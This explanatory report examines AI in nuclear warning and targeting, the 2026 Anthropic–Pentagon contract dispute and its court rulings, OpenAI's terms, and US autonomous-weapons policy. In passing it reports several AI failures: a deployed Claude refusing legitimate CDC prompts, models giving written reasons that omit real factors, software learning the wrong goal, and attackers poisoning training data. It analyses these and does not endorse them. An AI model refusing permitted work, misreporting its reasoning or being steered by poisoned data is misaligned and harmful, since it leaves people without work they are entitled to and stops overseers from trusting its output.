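Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system produces one false alarm a year and that leaders would launch on one in 100,000 of them. AI then cuts the false alarms to one every ten years. But because the system is almost always right and its explanations are fluent, leaders are now willing to launch on one false alarm in 1,000. The yearly risk of launching on a false alarm has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, despite the drop in false alarms. Leaders might instead stay as sceptical as before, and then the same software would reduce the risk tenfold.

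An enemy could also cause errors on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that attackers could corrupt training data or trick a model into distorting its analysis of warning data. Shanahan also mentions faked audio or video of political leaders.

AI seems most useful in detection when it alerts people to evidence of a mistake, such as two sensors disagreeing or a signal resembling reflected sunlight. It is more dangerous when it merges all the evidence into one high-confidence estimate. Petrov could reject the computer's conclusion partly because he could compare it with the images and with the radars, which had detected nothing. An officer given only a combined figure of 97% would have found that much harder. The Federation of American Scientists memo sensibly recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

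### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan think promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security. They propose that nuclear states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, and suggest 1 in 10,000,000 a year as an example. A state could then use any technology as long as the whole system's probability of accidental launch stayed below that maximum.

The idea comes from nuclear power. By 1986, American regulators had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which start from a fault and trace the ways safeguards might stop it or fail to. In Saltini and Pan's example, the fault is an AI model that invents data about a threat. Redundant systems may correct the data, human operators may catch the error by checking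 the original sources, or the error may go undetected and become the basis for a strike recommendation.

With invented figures, suppose that the model makes such an error once a year. The redundant systems miss one error in 1,000, the operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders launch on one in 100 of those that reach them. The risk is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000,000 a year

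This figure only just meets the ceiling and leaves no allowance for any other fault. It also assumes that errors which get past the redundant systems are no harder for people to spot than other errors. Operators whose screens show the same corrupted data might miss half of those errors instead of one in 100. The risk would then be 1 in 200,000 a year, or 50 times the ceiling, even with the same number of safeguards.

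Experience could never confirm that a country had met the target, because it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000,000. Reactor regulators can't wait long enough to confirm their own benchmark either. They can measure how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no similar way to measure how often a president told that 200 missiles are on their way would launch in response to a false alarm. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and want states to keep layers of redundant safeguards as well.

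It is also uncertain what would count as an accident. A launch based on invented data clearly would. But if an AI adviser correctly described a crisis and persuaded a leader that striking first was the best option, the launch would be deliberate, and the ceiling might not apply. The behaviour of the models in Payne's games is closer to the second case.

The ceiling looks unworkable as a treaty obligation for now, because each country would calculate its own number from secret assumptions and no other country could check it. The calculation would be more useful inside a government. It would require officials to list the ways a false warning could reach the president and to ask whether each human check used separate evidence. Saltini and Pan accept that states might find the risk impossible to quantify, or find that even the lowest achievable figure was too high. They think the attempt would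 still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a more modest proposal that could start sooner. It wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out a new fail-safe review, in which the country examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use, taking AI into account. The review wouldn't need an agreed number or foreign inspectors, but other countries would have to take its results on trust.

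## AI companies' contract terms: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Governments made the promises about nuclear launch, but in 2026 a supplier's limit on other weapons led to a fierce dispute in the United States. Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its AI model Claude for autonomous killing. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop this limit and blacklisted the company when it refused.

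American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, setting out the facts that neither side disputed.

### What Anthropic allowed and what it barred

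Under the terms in force in January 2026, the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the weapons limit on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, and called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's most capable AI systems too unreliable to run them, but he did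 not rule them out permanently. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on improving the systems' reliability.

Under these terms, an officer could have Claude read intercepted calls about the truck beside the barn, judge whether it carried a launcher and recommend a missile, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The military could not connect Claude to a launcher and let it choose which trucks to strike by itself. Amodei did not mention targeting support, but his definition permits it, and Claude's reported use through Maven in Iran would fall within the terms.

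Other cases are less clear. A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects and engages targets, but its crew can stop it, so people are not out of the loop "entirely". A laser that shoots down drones kills nobody, so it may not count as "lethal" under the contract.

Fortune (2026) reported on 21 February that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, which would have excluded far more uses. Lin mentions no such ban in the order. Anthropic had agreed during the talks to give up most of its restrictions, so Fortune may have been describing older terms.

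The limit existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the military used Claude, so it could have learned of a breach only from someone else.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services.

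Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of defence systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

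Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said the Pentagon's latest compromise came with legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, 2026).

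At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws.

The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum from two days earlier, which described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

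In his memorandum, Michael justified the designation by saying that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that it had asked for an approval role in operations, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir about Claude's part in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and that an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to Claude's use in the capture.

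### What the courts decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The designation she reviewed was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Despite the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in wartime, the evidence showed that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. Her ruling also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

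It did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other case, Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its suppliers and negotiate its terms.

That other case concerned the designation under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic lost it on 25 September in a 2–1 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

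Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and so would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority of the judges also said that Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. This is reasonable, since a company could train its next model to refuse work that the last one did. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, so they could discover a new refusal before a battle, though they could still miss one that appeared only in an untested situation.

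On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had appeared by early December. For now the other designation and the wider bans are not in force, but the exclusion under the 2018 law is, so the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work.

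### The missile-defence hypothetical

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role stems from a hypothetical question during the talks. According to Albergotti, Michael asked Amodei in early December 2025 whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

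The Philadelphia Inquirer, in a story from The Washington Post, dates the exchange to January and says it was about an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". In a court declaration, Michael dated the exchange to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception.

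Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. Amodei repeated on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate it.

Michael's later account partly supports Anthropic. In a March podcast, covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and recalled Anthropic's answer as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that". He said the company offered another exception for a drone swarm. He now complained that he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Perhaps Amodei gave a poor answer in December and Anthropic then wrote the exception into its drafts, but people outside the room can't confirm that without a transcript.

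Both sides accepted that a model may help shoot down a nuclear missile when no person can react in time, and the threshold rule supports them. The arrangement would be absurd if the Pentagon really had to telephone a company with 90 seconds left. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead would kill 200,000 people, that an interceptor would stop it, and that a shot at a false track has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting an airliner with 200 people aboard. A wrong shot would then kill two people on average, so firing is justified if the probability that the track is a real warhead exceeds 2/200,002, or about 1 in 100,000. The real threshold would be higher, because each wasted interceptor leaves one fewer for the next warhead, but it would still be very low.

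The exception would need careful wording. Patriot misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003, so permission to fire at missiles is in practice permission to fire at whatever the software classifies as a missile. Michael's example is safer in this respect because the interception takes place in space, where there are no airliners.

He also mentioned a laser that would automatically shoot down drones attacking a base where soldiers are asleep. A clause allowing automatic fire at unmanned objects would have covered both the missile and the laser, and nobody would have had to call Anthropic. It would not have covered a swarm that attacks people, and Michael also wanted a partner for autonomous weapons, "because someday it'll be real". This is hard to reconcile with Parnell's statement that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying such weapons.

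### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

On 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. One of the "red lines" in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract clause OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If no such rule applies, the clause does not forbid that use.

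OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives a date for the Pentagon's weapons directive, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so a future official could take it to mean whatever the policy is at the time.

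Less is known about the terms for Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late February officials told The Washington Post that both had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. A week later Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Both accounts come from the government, and neither includes the contract wording. OpenAI's contract also allows all lawful purposes but has further clauses, and the Google and xAI contracts could have them too.

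| Company | Written limit on weapons | Means of noticing or stopping a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No technical means once the military has deployed a model |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Filters run by OpenAI, cleared staff and a right to end the contract |
| Google and xAI | All lawful purposes, according to officials; further clauses unknown | Unknown |

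### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI's main technical argument is that its models run only in the cloud (in data centres), not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, and that the models supplied under its agreement therefore could not power them.

This is true of some weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in the cloud. A large cloud model would also be too slow to steer a drone through its final approach. If each answer took three seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel 90 metres between answers.

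But software can direct a weapon without steering it. Suppose a surveillance drone sends a picture of the parked truck to a data centre. A model there classifies the truck as a launcher and returns its coordinates, which the network passes to a missile battery as an order to fire. The missile flies for five minutes on its ordinary guidance, with no AI on board. The three-second delay is 1% of the flight time. If nobody had to approve the order, the model would have selected the target and started the engagement from hundreds of kilometres away.

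Running a model in the cloud limits where the computing happens, but it does not ensure that a person makes a decision after the model gives its answer and before a weapon is launched. Ordinary attack drones already depend on remote direction, and soldiers in the Maven trials sent approved targets over a network. An army could use the same network to send targets that no one had approved.

OpenAI's other safeguards are more relevant to that decision. The company runs its own classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model, and says its cleared engineers will work with the government. OpenAI fairly criticises rivals for relying mainly on written policies, as Anthropic did with its deployed models.

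A classifier can't always detect how the model's output will be used. If an officer asks the model to rank ten vehicles by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher, the request can look the same whether the ranking goes to an analyst or straight to a missile battery. To verify compliance with its limit, OpenAI would have to know what the military had connected to the model's output.

### The June 2026 memorandum

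A presidential memorandum of June 2026 turned the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers into a general rule that companies must not be able to block or degrade an AI system in use. It directed the government to end its contracts with companies that repeatedly break this rule, and ordered a revision of the Pentagon's weapons policy.

The rule against blocking concerns what a company can do to a working system, and a written limit alone does not affect how the system runs. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, so its old arrangement might have complied with the rule.

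OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards and can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model. A classifier that stopped a targeting request during an operation would block a system in use, at least for that request. If OpenAI may not let its classifiers block requests, they can only record a breach, and the company would have to object afterwards. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law creates a similar problem, because good intentions would not protect a company.

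Refusals that come from a model's training are another difficulty. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. A similar refusal in a command post could delay an operation even if no one at the company had chosen to interfere. The memorandum singles out repeat offenders, so it seems to allow for an occasional failure of this kind.

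### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need tools that will work in situations that contract negotiators did not foresee. Michael said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

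Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of Claude. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. A product may be unable to do a lawful task reliably, and its maker may be the first to know. Companies are also free to decline to sell a product for a particular use, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

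An AI company can't block a military use by refusing to sell if another supplier can do the job. Its refusal has more effect if the military already depends on its product, and in February Claude was among the few models available for classified work. The Pentagon could reduce that dependence by signing up other suppliers, as it was already doing. The blacklist went much further, because it stopped defence contractors from using Claude even for tasks that Anthropic's terms allowed.

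Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it may know little about how Claude performs on real wartime intelligence reports. The Pentagon can test Claude on such reports but knows less than Anthropic does about how Claude was trained. The two would need to share what they know to estimate how often Claude would mistake irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher.

Albergotti cites an argument from the legal site Lawfare that Congress should set the rules, and that a defence secretary and a chief executive should not negotiate such terms privately. The events of 27 February support this argument, because within a day the Pentagon dropped one supplier over a limit on autonomous weapons and signed an agreement with another that had weaker wording.

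Anthropic's limit would not have covered the reported strikes in Gaza or Iran even if the Pentagon had accepted it, because people approved the strikes. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar objects that the limit seems to treat the presence of a human approver as the central safeguard. Villar argues that software that turns data into ready-made targets deprives the approver of the context needed to judge whether an attack is lawful, and so can weaken human judgment as much as an autonomous weapon does. Villar does not object to tools that only present information and leave people to work out who or what may be a lawful target.

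This is a strong criticism of the limit as protection for civilians. An officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a Lavender target was male would have satisfied the limit. The criticism is less fair to Amodei, who named two uses that Anthropic would not support and did not claim that every other use was safe. Villar also goes too far in saying that AI does not infer contextual information. A current language model can connect a report that displaced families have moved into a house with a proposal to bomb that house, although this helps only if the approving officer has time to read the model's warning.

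A contract could follow Villar's distinction by letting Claude summarise intelligence but not nominate targets. The Pentagon would probably have rejected such a clause, since it had refused a much narrower one. Anthropic also would have been unable to check whether officers obeyed it.

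## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and what it leaves out

OpenAI's contract forbids the Pentagon to use its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. How much this rules out depends on the policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every attack, although people often say it does one or the other. It also does not cover most of the software that finds targets and presents them to an officer for approval.

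### Who selects the target

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. Selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Autonomous weapons select targets themselves, while an operator selects them for semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous.

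The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

Both kinds of weapon must allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, an officer who sends drones to hunt tanks in an empty valley for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the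 tanks before the drones attack.

The primer states that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Officials have nevertheless kept describing the directive as if it did. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded, "He is simply wrong." In 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such requirement. The official may have been describing what American forces do in practice, which could change without the rule changing.

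This weakens OpenAI's contract clause. If department policy requires human judgment but not human control, the clause may forbid very little.

### Senior review and testing

An autonomous weapon for the American military normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops may use the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Among other things, they check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off the attack or ask an operator if it cannot. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about such waivers.

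Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify when a battery is protecting a base from missiles. Emil Michael's anti-drone laser would also appear to qualify if someone on the base were monitoring it and could switch it off. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

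Exempt weapons must still pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the military must test them again after software changes. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and assigns an under secretary to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

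The office that oversees realistic testing may also have fewer people to do it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Fifty vehicles and one click

Suppose software at a headquarters combines drone video with radio signals and lists 50 vehicles as enemy tanks and rocket launchers. An officer approves the whole list with one click. The software then assigns each vehicle to a drone, and the drones attack.

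The drones are probably semi-autonomous weapons under the directive, because each vehicle on the list is an individual target and the officer's click selects it for engagement. The definition sets no minimum time for this decision and does not require the officer to look at the evidence for each vehicle.

If the officer spends five minutes on the list of 50 vehicles, each gets six seconds. If each vehicle has a well-calibrated 90% probability of being military, about five of the 50 will not be. Assuming independent errors, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For a 90% chance of a perfect list, each vehicle would need a probability of about 99.8%.

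Under the rule, an autonomous weapon needs no further intervention, and these drones could not attack without the officer's click. A critic could still argue that the software selected the targets, since selection means identification and the officer identified nothing. That is a fair description of what happened but a weak reading of the rule. A stronger objection is that six seconds per vehicle does not allow an appropriate level of judgment, though the directive gives no figure that would settle this.

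If the officer instead approves "any armoured vehicle in this area" and the drones search for targets, the drones are autonomous under the directive, even if they destroy the same 50 vehicles. A general class of targets, or even one model of tank, is not a specific target group, so no operator has selected the targets.

| What the officer approves | Category of the drones | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
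| 50 listed vehicles, with drones that can attack nothing else | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| 50 listed vehicles, with drones that also have a mode for choosing targets | Semi-autonomous in this attack, but the design has an autonomous mode | Required |
| Any armoured vehicle in the area, with an operator able to stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required, because this is not local defence |
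| Any armoured vehicle in the area, with no radio link | Autonomous | Required |

The change in category reflects a difference in risk. If a television crew drives into the area in an armoured car after the officer's approval, the drones with a list should ignore the car, while those that search for targets by class may attack it. But if the car was already there and the software put it on the list, both groups will attack it unless the officer notices. The Pentagon requires senior officials to examine the drones that search by class, but its directive does not require anyone to examine the program that produced the list.

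### Software outside the rule

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" and takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Maven would fall outside the directive on this reading.

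When a drone's own computer ranks vehicles for its pilot, the military must test the ranking because it is a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same model runs on a server at headquarters and sends the pilot the same ranking, the directive's testing duties probably do not apply, although the model will make the same mistakes.

The law of war still applies to any attack based on such software's output, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for testing all of the department's AI. But those principles are very general and do not require the detailed checks that the directive requires for weapons.

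### Three ways to close the gap

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to software that commands weapons and directs forces. They argue that the existing definition already depends on what the operator does rather than what the system is made of. A program that selected targets and sent drones to attack them without human approval would therefore count as an autonomous weapon system wherever it ran, including a cloud model such as OpenAI's.

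It would not change the category of the 50-vehicle attack, because that software waits for a click. Bondar and Mande also say that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their own definition. A translation program or a weather forecast can lead to a kill. If the Pentagon sent 20 such tools for senior review, and each had one substantial update a month, officials would face 240 reviews a year, about one every working day. They would soon approve harmless programs with little scrutiny, and might start treating weapons the same way. Bondar and Mande presumably do not want this either, because they want the military to adopt autonomy faster.

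In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan proposes keeping the existing categories and tightening their terms. Tan says the Pentagon has not explained how narrow a specific target group must be, and suggests that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad. The directive already rules that out by excluding general classes. In Tan's other example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is much harder to say whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

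At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 13 kilometres by then, an area of roughly 560 square kilometres. Drones that look for tanks across that whole area are searching for a class of target, regardless of what the officer approved. The requirement to break off or consult an operator when an attack no longer matches the commander's intentions suggests that the drones should not continue on their own. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot consult an operator, so it would have to break off the attack.

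Clearer definitions would help the lawyers and engineers who handle such cases, but would do little about the list of 50 vehicles, because each vehicle counts as a selected target under even the strictest definition. Tan recognises that AI now does much of its work before anyone aims a weapon, and wants the revision to address this, but does not propose a rule.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want rules for AI decision support. They would put guidelines inside Directive 3000.09 and add purchasing standards, research and training. For each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The software would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a means or method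 of warfare. They also want more testing, since a program can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. For example, it might rank low-value targets above important ones because the low-value targets are easier to confirm.

This is the only one of these proposals that would stop the officer from approving 50 vehicles with one click. It would also take time. If each vehicle needed three minutes at each of four stages, the list would take one person ten hours, or ten people one hour. At the early pace of the war with Iran, about 450 targets a day, the same review would take 90 hours of work a day, or about a dozen people working eight-hour shifts. That seems practical for targets that stay still. The delay is a more serious problem for a launcher that will leave in five minutes, and the rule would need an exception for such cases that commanders could not use for other targets.

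The records may also be less useful than they look, because a model's written reasons can omit factors that affected its output, as GPT-3.5's often did in the crisis simulation. A log of what evidence the officer saw and for how long might be more reliable than the model's explanation.

Rules for all decision support could burden harmless tools, just as the broad version of Bondar and Mande's proposal would. A program that counts fuel trucks does not need a lawyer's approval for each update, and requiring one might drive staff back to unrecorded spreadsheets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways avoid part of this problem by attaching personal accountability only to target generation and recommendations of lethal force. Image-recognition software is harder to classify because it may label trucks on a map harmlessly for months before somebody connects the map to a program that nominates targets. A rule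 would have to apply again at that point, even if nobody had changed the model.

### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also contains the rule against suppliers blocking AI systems, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No revised version had appeared publicly by early December.

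The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing the changes. The law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change and explain why, but not to tell the public. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge what the policy requires only from the 2023 version.

The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI is reliable and controllable, but it does not say whether the new rule should be stricter. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A commander could meet that definition by switching a system off after its first mistake, without having approved any attack beforehand.

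Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would move too fast without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should put the central role of human judgment into law. A directive is department policy, which a later secretary can rewrite.

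### What Congress may add

Congress has been considering such a law in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the directive's review process into law, keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explain in more detail what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

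The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces. But the supervision requirement, read literally, would be stricter than the directive. Nobody can supervise a drone that has lost its radio link, so a weapon built to choose targets while jammed might not comply.

The Senate bill may also apply to more than weapons. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. That would cover the program that listed the 50 vehicles, although the officer's click might count as appropriate human judgment.

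The House proposal covers decision support more directly. A section of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, taken from a subcommittee draft in May, would make the Pentagon revise its policies for autonomous weapons and for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and records. The requirements would be "risk-informed", which should allow lighter rules for the fuel-counting program than for the one that nominates targets. The Pentagon would still decide what counts as material influence.

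A separate bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, whereas the directive's wording is "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", a guided missile that follows a target chosen by a pilot could count as autonomous, since it completes the engagement alone.

None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December, two months into the fiscal year, and no agreed text from the two chambers had appeared. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its bill, but the motion needed 60 votes, and a senator moved to take the bill up again on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

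### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is supposed to bring the services' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters.

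*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set out in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The Senate committee's bill provides for one, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the provision as permission, while the Arms Control Association describes it as a mandate. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

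Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", so it may develop and buy weapons as well as use them. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must test weapons and submit them for senior review, while combatant commanders must use them only in the ways officials have approved. A command that both developed and used weapons would need both sets of duties, but the directive does not require a new combatant command to test weapons or submit them for review.

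## International law and the talks at the United Nations

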